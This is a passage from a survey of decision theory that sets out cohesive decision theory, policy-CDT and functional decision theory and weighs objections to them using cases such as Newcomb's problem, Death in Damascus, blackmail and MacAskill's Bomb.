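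Binding would also help in a longer version of Death in Damascus that Meacham takes from Reed Richter. The man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will then eat anyone still in the desert. As he walks toward one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back. He wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty, before going to whichever city is nearer. He could have foreseen this and spent those hours in a tavern instead.

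Meacham rejects the Binding Principle, as he rejects appeals to mixed acts, because giving an agent new options produces a different decision problem, and a good result there doesn't excuse a bad result in the original. He accepts that a theory shouldn't be faulted for a result that no theory could avoid without binding, but some theories can avoid these results without it.

The principle also helps CDT less than it helps EDT. Binding lets an evidential agent do well with transparent boxes and in the baseball bets. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made the prediction before the agent was born, a causal agent would take both boxes even if she could bind herself from birth, because she never had a chance to influence the prediction.

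As an example of a theory that doesn't need binding, Meacham describes cohesive decision theory, on which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do. Let $s$ be a complete strategy, which assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, desires and options she might have. Its value is

$$\text{CoEU}(s)=\sum_i P_0(w_i : s)\,u_0(w_i),$$

where $P_0$ and $u_0$ are her initial probabilities and utilities, and $P_0(w_i : s)$ is the probability of the world $w_i$ on the supposition that she follows $s$. This supposition can be evidential or causal. She finds the best strategy and performs the act it assigns to her present situation, so what she has learned since the beginning still affects what she does.

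The theory has odd results of its own. Its evidential version implies that she should leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million. It also implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar where she expects to give in and drink, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober, and the formula evaluates that strategy as if she were certain to follow it.

### Following the policy one would have chosen

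Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar repair, which they call policy-CDT. The agent evaluates whole policies from some point before the first decision and then keeps to the best one. In Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the buyer has four policies: pay the 20 cents, buy box 1, buy box 2, or buy nothing. Buying nothing is 20 cents better than paying, whatever is in the boxes, so he won't pay.

This removes the sure loss, but he may still lose money. The boxes are already full or empty by Monday. If he evaluates his policies that day, at least one box looks worth 50 cents more than its price, as in the single-choice version, so he adopts the policy of buying it. He loses 25 cents on average, more than the 20 cents he has saved. If he had evaluated his policies before Sunday's prediction, he would have chosen to buy nothing and avoided both losses.

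So policy-CDT's recommendations depend heavily on the starting point, and it has no obvious way to choose one. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If policy-CDT starts from just before her first decision, it recommends one-boxing on Saturday, because on Thursday a commitment could still have affected the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the scan, and policy-CDT would recommend two-boxing, even though the peppermint seems irrelevant to Newcomb's problem.

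Meacham's possible answer is to begin from the beliefs the agent ought to have had with no evidence. Those beliefs don't change when someone offers her a peppermint. But starting from them takes the theory further from ordinary CDT, whose defenders may not want to take one box on Saturday in either case.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's other objection, a different person makes each decision. Suppose the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the 20 cents. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and use the same decision theory. If they both follow ordinary CDT, she pays. Policy-CDT was meant to prevent this payment, but neither of them makes both decisions, so it is unclear whose policy should apply.

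Meacham sketches a theory that could cover the couple by choosing a strategy for every possible agent at once. But this would extend the alcoholic's problem to other people. If the husband buys nothing under the best joint strategy, the wife should refuse to pay on Monday, even if she knows he will buy a box.

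## How logical decision theories handle the same cases

Policy-CDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory both have the agent do what she would have wanted at some earlier time, so each needs a way to pick that time. An agent who follows a logical decision theory (LDT) instead imagines her decision procedure giving a different answer and takes into account everything that depends on that answer, including past events.

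### From timeless to functional decision theory

These theories began as posts on an internet forum. In August 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* described the problem from the position of an AI's decision program $S$, which receives an input $X$ and must return an output. Dai reasons that if $S$ returns $Y$ instead of $Z$, any program that runs $S$ on $X$ as a subroutine will also get $Y$, and so will any program that uses a differently written but logically equivalent routine. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, which may run $S$ in several places, and the AI chooses the output that makes this program run as the AI prefers.

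Later that month, Yudkowsky summarized his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Its central rule is that an agent should choose as if it controlled the logical output of the computation it carries out. In 2010, he developed this into timeless decision theory (TDT), using causal diagrams in which some nodes stand for the outputs of computations.

TDT and Dai's proposal treat new information differently, as a problem called counterfactual mugging shows. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays her $10,000, provided he predicts she would have paid after heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. A policy of paying leaves her with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050.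 A policy of refusing leaves her with $100 either way.

An agent who has seen heads and updated on it considers only the $100 loss. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay at that point, although beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing. A timeless agent who updates in the ordinary way also refuses. Dai's agent, who follows what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), pays because she still counts what would have happened after tails. Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal agent as the one with the best policy, or mapping from observations to acts, averaged over all possible histories of the world.

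Functional decision theory (FDT) combines two ideas that Soares and Fallenstein treated as separate advances, choosing whole policies and using logical counterfactuals. Logical counterfactuals are claims about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares set out FDT in 2017, and Soares and Levinstein defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in a philosophy journal in 2020. Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, but they usually present a simpler one that evaluates single acts.

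### Where the agent intervenes

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Neither causes the other's answer, but both answers depend on the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors have no such link, because one would still be pink if the other were green. A good predictor is like a second calculator, since her prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

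FDT and CDT use the same kind of formula:

$$\text{CDT: } U(a)=\sum_s P\big(s\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{Act}=a)\big)\,u(a,s)$$

$$\text{FDT: } U(a)=\sum_s P\big(s\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big)\,u(a,s)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $a$ is the act under evaluation, $s$ is a state of the world, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of the outcome.
- $P$ gives the agent's probabilities.
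- $G$ is her diagram of what depends on what. For FDT, it includes logical as well as causal dependence.
- $x$ is what she has observed. A CDT agent has already updated $P$ on her observations, whereas an FDT agent treats them as an input to her procedure.
- $\text{FDT}(P,G,x)$ is a variable in her model that stands for the output of her own procedure, given those inputs. She can reason about this variable without yet knowing its value.
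- $\mathrm{do}$ is an operation from Judea Pearl's theory of causal models. It sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone.

The difference is easiest to see in a diagram. All the arrows run downward, and brackets mark the variable that the agent sets.

```
 CDT: set the act                FDT: set the output

   Predisposition               [Procedure's output]
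     /        \                     /        \
  [Act]    Prediction             Act     Prediction
     \        /                     \        /
       Payoff                         Payoff
```

On the left, setting the act cuts its link with the agent's predisposition, so the prediction doesn't change. On the right, the act and the prediction both depend on the variable she sets, so they change together. In Newcomb's problem, an output of "one box" makes the opaque box very likely to be full, so FDT recommends one-boxing.

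EDT also recommends taking one box, but unlike FDT, it counts every correlation. The gene that makes people chew gum and get throat abscesses isn't computing anyone's decision, so an FDT agent chews gum. Soares and Levinstein describe a predictor who looks only at eye color, because 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes, since her decision procedure has no bearing on that prediction.

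EDT and FDT also disagree about a letter from an honest and accurate predictor. He tells a homeowner that he has written to her only because either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and will not pay. Termites would cost her $1,000,000. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that she has no termites, so EDT recommends it. An FDT agent reasons that her answer affects whether she receives the letter, but not whether she has termites. If the probability of termites is $t$, a policy of paying costs $1,000,000t + 1,000(1-t)$ dollars on average, and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000t$ dollars. She therefore refuses, as a CDT agent does.

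All this assumes that the agent already has the right diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares take the diagram as given, because nobody has a general method for working out logical dependence.

### A predictor who fails just this once

Yudkowsky and Soares trace CDT's failures to the worlds it uses to evaluate acts, a fault they call "impossible interventions". Suppose a causal agent has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and found $1,000. Asked what would have happened had she taken only the opaque box, she will say she would have left with nothing. But a perfect predictor would have foreseen that choice and filled the box, so her answer describes a world in which the predictor is wrong this once.

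The same thing happens with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. An agent who is certain she will take both boxes thinks the opaque box is 1 percent likely to be full, and she uses the same figure when she evaluates taking only the opaque box. She therefore evaluates one-boxing as if the predictor had a 99 percent chance of being wrong about it.

A causal theorist can answer that evaluating an act doesn't require believing that one will perform it. An engineer can work out what would happen if a sound bridge lost a cable without expecting it to. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They say that the imagined worlds, which they call hypotheticals, "are not themselves beliefs", and that a causal agent in Damascus never believes he can escape Death. FDT also relies on impossible worlds, because a fixed procedure has only one output for a given input.

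Yudkowsky had already granted in 2010 that timeless agents imagine impossible worlds, but he thought causal agents were worse off because they can know that the worlds they imagine are impossible. He also considers a test that a causal theorist might propose, in which an outside force unknown to the predictor presses the one-box button for an agent who was going to take both boxes. She gets nothing, as CDT implies. Yudkowsky replies that she could instead try one-boxing once out of curiosity. The predictor would have foreseen her curiosity, so she would then have to change her forecast. Each test relies on its own side's view of what it means to act differently, so neither settles the matter.

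The causal theorist's answer is less convincing when the agent goes on to perform the act. Suppose the predictor has filled the opaque box in 63 of the last 100 cases, and an agent who hasn't yet considered her own inclinations thinks it is 63 percent likely to be full. A third button takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays $500 if the opaque box is full. She expects to gain $215 from the bet, so she presses the button, but an accurate predictor has left the box empty. Self-updating solves this, because she becomes certain that she will take both boxes and stops expecting the opaque box to be full. It doesn't help the man in Damascus, who still gives himself an even chance of survival whichever city he goes to.

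Proponents still make this complaint. The 2026 revision of LessWrong's entry on causal decision theory objects that CDT relies on imagined worlds that are visibly incoherent and that it recommends poor bets in Death in Damascus. In the entry's main example, the language model Opus 4.6 plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and CDT recommends defecting even if the model knows that most copies reason and choose alike. The entry describes FDT as also a causal theory, but one that intervenes at a different point. It adds that Dai suspects a finished theory might instead build on an improved version of EDT.

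### Death in Damascus without an equilibrium

Suppose again that fleeing costs the man $1,000 and that Death is a perfect predictor. If his procedure's output is "stay", he and Death are both in Damascus, and he ends up with $0. If it is "flee", they are both in Aleppo, and he ends up with −$1,000. So he stays if he follows FDT.

CDT uses the man's probability of fleeing, $f$, to estimate where Death is. Under FDT, Death's location follows from the output the man is considering, so $f$ doesn't appear in the calculation. He can notice that he is leaning toward Aleppo without changing the value of staying or fleeing, so his deliberation doesn't loop, and he doesn't need a deliberational equilibrium or a mixed act. This is also true if Death is fallible. At 99 percent reliability, staying is worth $10,000 and fleeing $9,000.

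FDT thus removes decision instability from this case. But Gallow's theorem shows that a theory whose ranking never depends on act probabilities must violate one of his premises, and FDT violates the causal Sure Thing Principle. If a predictor adds the same bonus to every option when she expects a certain act, FDT counts the bonus in favor of that act, although the agent can't causally influence the bonus. A defender would say that the principle should cover only states that don't depend on the procedure's output.

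The man in Ahmed's Dicing with Death buys the coin if he follows FDT. If survival is worth 10, choosing either city himself is worth 0 to him, and buying the coin is worth 5 minus the fee.

Soares and Levinstein add a case in which FDT recommends a causally dominated act. The man can go to either city for free or climb Mount Olympus. If he dies on the mountain, he gets to talk with the gods.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
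|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

No matter where Death is, each city is better than Olympus, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so the climb gets him 500 and either city gets him nothing. Soares and Levinstein think climbing is clearly right. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already rejected this reasoning, so the case may not persuade the people it is meant for.

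### Egan's cases

Egan's examples contain no predictor, which makes them harder for FDT to handle. Soares and Levinstein suggest that being a psychopath may consist in how one would act in various circumstances. On this reading, Paul's decision procedure determines both whether he presses the button and whether he is a psychopath. If it output "press", he would be a psychopath, so he refrains.

In Murder Lesion, the lesion can't change the output of a fixed function, so it must affect Mary's behavior in some other way. In one version that Soares and Levinstein describe, some people shoot or refrain automatically, whatever FDT recommends, and the lesion makes automatic shooting more likely. FDT's recommendation matters only for the rest, who are no more or less likely to have the lesion than anyone else. For them, shooting has its initial expected value of 2, so FDT recommends it.

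Soares and Levinstein accept this result, saying that people who shoot may do worse on average, but only because of factors outside an FDT agent's control. Joyce said much the same about the device that switches the lesion on regardless of what Mary prefers. Soares and Levinstein also note that one could model the Psychopath Button in this second way, in which case Paul should presumably press. So FDT supports Egan's intuitions only on some accounts of how the trait and the decision are connected.

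### Death's rule for giving warnings

An updateless agent who meets Death needs to know something that the earlier calculation left out. As Arbital points out, Death can't warn everyone who is about to die, because some people would respond by going somewhere safe. So the agent has to ask how Death decides whom to warn. Arbital considers two rules:

- **Rule K:** Death warns a man only if he will die despite the warning. Otherwise Death says nothing, even if the man then dies without warning.
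- **Rule L:** Death warns a man only if he will die despite the warning. Otherwise Death says nothing and spares him.

Suppose the man spends his ordinary days in Damascus. The daily chance of a fatal accident is 100 in a million in both Damascus and Aleppo and 10 in a million in a good hospital, and the three risks are independent. His daily risk of death then depends on what he would do if Death warned him.

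| What he does if warned | Risk per million under Rule K | Risk per million under Rule L |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | 100 | 100 |
| Flees to Aleppo | About 200 | 100 |
| Goes to the hospital | About 110 | 10 |

Under Rule K, a man who flees when warned can die from accidents in both cities. If there is one in Aleppo, Death warns him, and he flees there and dies. If there is one only in Damascus, a warning would save him, so Death stays silent and he dies at home. Staying is therefore best. Under Rule L, he dies only on days when the place he would flee to is fatal, so he should choose the safest place he can find.

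If he doesn't know the rule, he has to assign it a probability. On these figures, the hospital is better unless he is at least 90 percent confident of Rule K. He can work this out in a single calculation, without observing his own inclinations.

The advice under Rule L is still strange. A man who hears the warning and goes to the hospital will die there. His policy benefits him only on days when Death says nothing, and he knows that Death has warned him today.

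### Bets and promises

Under FDT, the man in Damascus doesn't buy the survival ticket. Death will be in whichever city his procedure selects, so the ticket always loses a dollar. A CDT agent at even odds between the cities thinks the ticket is a bargain. FDT avoids this bad bet by removing the instability that led to those odds.

Suppose the seller in the Adversarial Offer predicts by modeling the buyer's decision procedure. Whichever box the procedure selects is then probably empty, so a buyer who follows FDT expects to lose 25 cents by buying it, which is what buyers actually lose on average. He therefore keeps his dollar. Both boxes are now probably full, but he doesn't regret his choice, because he reasons that if he had been going to buy one, it would probably have been empty.

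This protection depends on how the seller makes her predictions. Suppose she has merely noticed that left-handed people prefer box 1. FDT then treats her prediction as fixed, just as CDT does, and at least one box again looks worth 50 cents more than its price. A defender could say that if she still predicts FDT agents well, her predictions must depend on their decision procedure. That may be right, but the buyer has to recognize it before he chooses.

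The version with an opt-out tests dynamic consistency. On Monday, an FDT buyer knows that he will buy nothing on Tuesday, so he refuses to pay 20 cents to cancel the sale. His decisions on the two days are consistent. The married couple whose case was a problem for policy-CDT also agree if both use FDT. The wife can rely on her husband to buy nothing, and neither needs to choose a starting point for a joint policy.

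In Parfit's Hitchhiker, FDT tells the man to pay once he is in town. He treats being in town as the input to his procedure and asks what would follow from each output. Suppose the driver judges promises correctly 99 percent of the time. Compared with a free ride to safety, the two outputs are worth

$$\text{pay: } 0.99(-1{,}000)+0.01(-1{,}000{,}000)=-10{,}990,$$

$$\text{refuse: } 0.99(-1{,}000{,}000)+0.01(0)=-990{,}000.$$

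The FDT agent wants to pay both in the desert and later in town, so FDT removes the dynamic inconsistency that CDT and EDT have here. But to evaluate refusing, he imagines that he probably died in the desert, even though he can see that he is in town. This makes it hard to maintain Yudkowsky's earlier claim that only causal agents imagine worlds they can know to be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that both CDT and FDT use impossible worlds, and they defend FDT's use of them on the grounds that it leads to better results.

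### Why such an agent would not bind or rewrite itself

Yudkowsky explains the case for reflective consistency through an imaginary agent, Gloria. Her "decision-type" is the sort of choice she makes in a given problem. She knows what each decision-type leads to, picks the one with the best outcome and acts accordingly. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box.

A causal agent does just as well as Gloria if she has advance notice and can bind herself, but Gloria does better when the problem comes as a surprise after the prediction. A causal agent who expects such surprises would resolve to do whatever Gloria would do, at least where the prediction comes after her resolution. Gloria doesn't need resolutions, since she already makes the choice she would have bound herself to.

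Yudkowsky and Soares make the same claim for FDT and test it on a blackmail case. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the victim sends her $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. An FDT agent refuses as long as the chance of being targeted by mistake is below one in a thousand, because refusing then costs less than $1,000 on average.

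Occasionally the blackmailer makes a mistake, and the agent loses $1,000,000 by refusing to pay $1,000. Even with the letter in her hand, she doesn't want to switch to CDT, because when she considers paying, she still imagines a world in which blackmailers target her more often. This makes her consistent, but someone who thinks she should pay will just say she is making a mistake she can't recognize.

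### Which problems count as fair

The claim that an LDT agent wouldn't rewrite itself covers only certain problems, because someone could always punish people for using a particular theory. In 2010, Yudkowsky defined two classes of problems. In an action-determined problem, the only thing about the agent that affects the outcome is what she has actually done so far. In a decision-determined problem, the outcome may also depend on her decision-type in any decision she faces during the problem. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, because the prediction depends on a choice she has yet to make.

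Causal agents do as well as anyone in action-determined problems, and they have no reason to bind or rewrite themselves there. Gloria does as well as anyone in the larger class, almost by definition, since Yudkowsky stipulates that she knows what each decision-type leads to and picks the best. The dispute is over whether the larger class is the right test of a theory.

Arbital defends the larger class using the hitchhiker case. A causal theorist might object that the driver is only reading the man's face, and that an ideal causal agent would control his expression. Arbital's reply is that most people can't control their faces that well, so what they will do in town affects what the driver sees in the desert. A decision theory for such people should cover this situation. That is a good reason to study the larger class, but it doesn't show that the most profitable decision-type always produces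 rational acts. Schwarz rejects that inference in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that it is rational to take both boxes even when they are transparent, although most people who do so get only $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares later called a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in it. They say that FDT is, so far as they know, reflectively stable in fair problems when the agent's beliefs are accurate, and that they haven't found a fair problem in which a rival theory does better. But they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behavior, yet the FDT agent is always punished, while agents with other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair to the FDT agent and would compare her result with that of a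 causal agent who is punished for acting like a copy of himself. They have no general method for finding the equivalent problem for another theory, or for telling whether one exists.

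## Whether logical decision theories are themselves consistent

FDT gives the man in Damascus steady advice, and in Parfit's Hitchhiker it has the hitchhiker keep his promise once he is in town. To get these results, the agent supposes first that his decision procedure has one output, then that it has another. But a fixed procedure with fixed inputs has only one output, just as 6,288 + 1,048 has only one sum. If the output in Newcomb's problem is "take both boxes", the claim that it is "take one box" is mathematically false, and the agent has to work out what would be the case if it were true.

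### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both, and suppose that a procedure that in fact outputs 2 outputs 1 instead. Then 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from each side gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000. An empty box and a full one now hold the same amount, so the agent can't compare her options.

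In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises the problem that FDT requires an agent to suppose that FDT recommends something it doesn't, which is logically impossible. Mathematicians also reason from impossible suppositions when they prove something by contradiction, but anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also hold a million dollars and a round square.

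Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent under such a supposition. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she couldn't add up her winnings. But arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so she would be certain both of arithmetic and of something it rules out, which is incoherent. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a theorem of Joyce's that derives expected utility maximization from simpler constraints on preference, and the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act.

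FDT also needs a rule for how much else changes when an agent supposes that it recommends a different act. Suppose it recommends one act in Newcomb's problem and another in a blackmail case. If the agent may not hold the blackmail recommendation fixed while supposing a different one in Newcomb's problem, she might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that far more would change. He reasons that the laws of physics rely on mathematics, so a world with different arithmetic might contain no atoms and nothing of value.

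One reply is that an agent who is still deciding doesn't yet know her output, so she can't derive the contradiction. Arbital compares her to someone who hasn't noticed that 91 is 7 × 13. He can suppose that 91 is prime and reason sensibly for a while, as long as he doesn't treat it as prime on some occasions and composite on others. According to Arbital, CDT agents make something like this mistake when they imagine one copy of a procedure changing its output while the other copies keep theirs. This reply explains how an agent can entertain an impossible supposition, but not which conclusions she should draw from it. It also doesn't help a program that can inspect its own code and prove what it will do before it has finished comparing its options.

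Demski, in comments on MacAskill's essay, points to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It partly answers the worry about coherence, because it doesn't require certainty about everything one's beliefs imply. But Demski says that the method so far yields only conditional probabilities, which makes the resulting theory closer to EDT. He admits that the lack of logical counterfactuals would seem damning if some other theory could do without them. He doubts that any can, because if physics is ultimately mathematics, supposing a different physical act also means supposing different mathematics.

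Schwarz denies that CDT has this problem. On his account, asking what would happen if the agent took one box involves supposing that her decision procedure also outputs "one box", and nothing about that is impossible. He asks why FDT agents don't suppose something similarly ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here".

That would avoid the contradiction, but the theory would still need a rule for using the supposition. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, considers treating it as news. Suppose a gene makes people likely to two-box, and the predictor checks only for the gene. An agent who received the news that she is the one-boxing kind would become confident that she lacks the gene and that the box is full, so she would take one box. FDT is supposed to ignore that correlation, and a theory that takes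 it into account is a version of EDT.

### Causal graphs and proof searches

Two partial formalizations make logical counterfactuals exact in some cases. One is the causal graph of timeless decision theory, in which the agent sets the node for the output of her decision procedure. Setting the node deletes whatever would otherwise determine the output. Nothing left in the graph then implies the actual output, so supposing a different one creates no contradiction.

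Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. A single node determines both players' acts, so setting it to "cooperate" yields $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" yields $1,000.

The graph gives this answer because someone drew it with a single node. Arbital concedes that it is unclear whether such graphs can represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. If the twin's procedure differs slightly from the agent's, it needs its own node, and no rule specifies how the first node affects the second.

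In the other formalization, the agent works within a fixed system, such as basic arithmetic, and searches for proofs of what follows from each of its possible outputs. Arbital illustrates the idea with programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other. But by Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true", it can prove $S$ itself. The argument goes as follows:

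1. Let $S$ be the claim that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If $S$ is provable, each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so $S$ is true.
3. The system can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $S$.
4. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it would gain by defecting. PrudentBot, a more refined program, defects in that case but cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. It never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

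One achievement of proof search is that two programs with different code can cooperate without anyone having drawn a graph that links them. But Arbital acknowledges strange edge cases in which proof search gives the wrong counterfactuals. A well-known example is the five-and-ten problem, in which a program can take either $5 or $10. Suppose it first looks for a proof that "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If it finds one, it takes the $5.

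Suppose the statement is provable. The program then takes the $5, which makes the first half true. The program doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, which is also used to prove that two FairBots cooperate, the statement is therefore provable, and the program takes the $5 instead of the $10.

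Demski mentions a later version in which what the agent can prove determines which outputs count as possible. Even a program with only one actual output then has several possible outputs to compare. He describes this as a toy model that suggests a general account may exist.

### When two procedures count as the same

FDT needs to distinguish a predictor who models the agent's procedure from one who has merely noticed a correlation. MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator computes the sum and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks the choice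 between these readings is arbitrary, and that it is just as arbitrary to say whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm.

A reader of *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replies that the philosopher David Chalmers has a plausible account of when a physical system implements a computation, and suggests that on this account the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. Demski adds that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on computation already needs facts about which computations a system implements. These are reasonable answers, but MacAskill also worries that on most accounts a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as an agent's procedure, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision.

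An account of when two procedures are the same wouldn't settle how to treat similar ones, and a predictor seldom has an exact copy of the agent's procedure. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether a different output from the language model Claude Opus 4.6 would mean a different output from Opus 4.7. The answer can't depend just on how often the two models agree, since FDT is supposed to ignore mere correlation, or on irrelevant resemblances, such as telling similar jokes.

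Without an answer, it is unclear how often FDT recommends one-boxing. MacAskill describes a predictor who relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anyone's decision procedure, so FDT apparently recommends two-boxing, as it does when the predictor looks only at eye color. MacAskill objects that the intuition in favor of one-boxing doesn't depend on the predictor's method.

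Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against such weak predictors. But he suggests that a person's nationality may be partly connected with her reasoning. Perhaps 10 percent of Scots read a fairy tale in childhood that influences how they think about the boxes. If one of them had decided differently, the others who read it might have too, and the predictor's statistics would have been slightly different.

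MacAskill also objects that a tiny physical change could turn a mere cause of someone's behavior into a predictor, so that FDT's advice would suddenly switch. Demski answers that every theory's advice switches somewhere, for instance when one act's expected utility overtakes another's. Whether this answer works depends on whether subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Let $c$ be the amount by which an output of "one box" raises the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing gains $1,000,000c$ dollars in expectation and costs 1,000, so FDT recommends it when $c$ is above 0.001. If $c$ rises gradually as the process becomes more like the agent's reasoning, the two acts have equal expected utility at the point where the advice changes, so the switch is not odd. If dependence is all or nothing, $c$ can jump from 0 to almost 1, and MacAskill's objection succeeds.

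### One box or two, depending on the predictor

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also makes the answer depend on the predictor's method, but argues that CDT gives the right advice in every version. Neal first describes a version that someone could actually carry out, in which the predictor learns facts about people, such as their age and the courses they have taken, and relies on statistical patterns. EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, but Neal argues that taking both is clearly rational in these realistic cases.

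According to Neal, a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participants' thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is conscious too, and a participant can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box.

Suppose she gives probability $s$ to being the simulation and wants the real participant to be rich. One-boxing causes a gain of $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and a loss of $1,000 if she is real, so CDT recommends it when

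$$1{,}000{,}000\,s>1{,}000\,(1-s),$$

that is, when $s$ is greater than 1/1,001. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal shows that she may do best to choose at random.

This lets a causal theorist take one box without logical counterfactuals, but only if the simulation is conscious and cares about someone else's money. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* raises both problems against defenders of FDT who use the same idea. One can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and a selfish simulation has no reason to care what the person outside receives.

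Neal and the logical theorists also disagree about voting. Arbital treats a voter as deciding for everyone who reasons as she does, so her decision can affect the result even when no single vote would. Neal thinks CDT correctly recommends staying home if the voter cares only about the result, though most people have other motives. The two views differ partly because Arbital assumes that many voters share a decision procedure, which again raises the question of how similar their reasoning has to be.

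### Acts that are worse in the agent's actual situation

Schwarz would reject FDT because of what it recommends, even if the logical theorist had a complete account of counterfactuals. In one of his examples, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin the victim. FDT can recommend refusing, on the grounds that blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. Schwarz objects that the victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of her options.

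A reader points out that FDT would still recommend paying if the blackmailer targeted people by mistake often enough, but Schwarz replies that the blackmailer might not make mistakes that often.

Schwarz accepts that people who refuse to pay blackmailers may do better over a lifetime, but he would get this advantage by changing what people want. If an agent is proud enough to prefer ruin for both sides to giving in, refusing is rational for him under CDT, and blackmailers who know this avoid him. An agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own has a causal reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. One objection is that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and her strategy. The proposal also doesn't help someone who cares only about money.

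In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would much rather have a miserable life than none. He also has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, while a CDT agent with the same father has none and is happier.

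One reader objects that the two men don't face the same problem, because only the FDT agent's existence depends on his answer. A causal theorist will reply that both men already exist. But the happier man, who follows CDT, exists only because his father followed FDT instead. So the case shows that following CDT can be an advantage when others follow FDT, which is weaker evidence for CDT than it first appears.

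MacAskill's Bomb case doesn't have this complication. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes:

- **Left** contains a bomb that will certainly burn her to death if she takes the box.
- **Right** is empty, and taking it costs $100.

A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she expected the agent to take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She wrote in a note that she predicted Right and that the bomb is in Left.

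FDT recommends Left. Let $L$ be the number of dollars the agent would pay to avoid burning to death. A policy of taking Left costs her $L/10^{24}$ dollars on average, while a policy of taking Right costs her 100 dollars, so Left is the better policy unless $L$ exceeds $10^{26}$. But the agent can see that Left will kill her. MacAskill says that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one.

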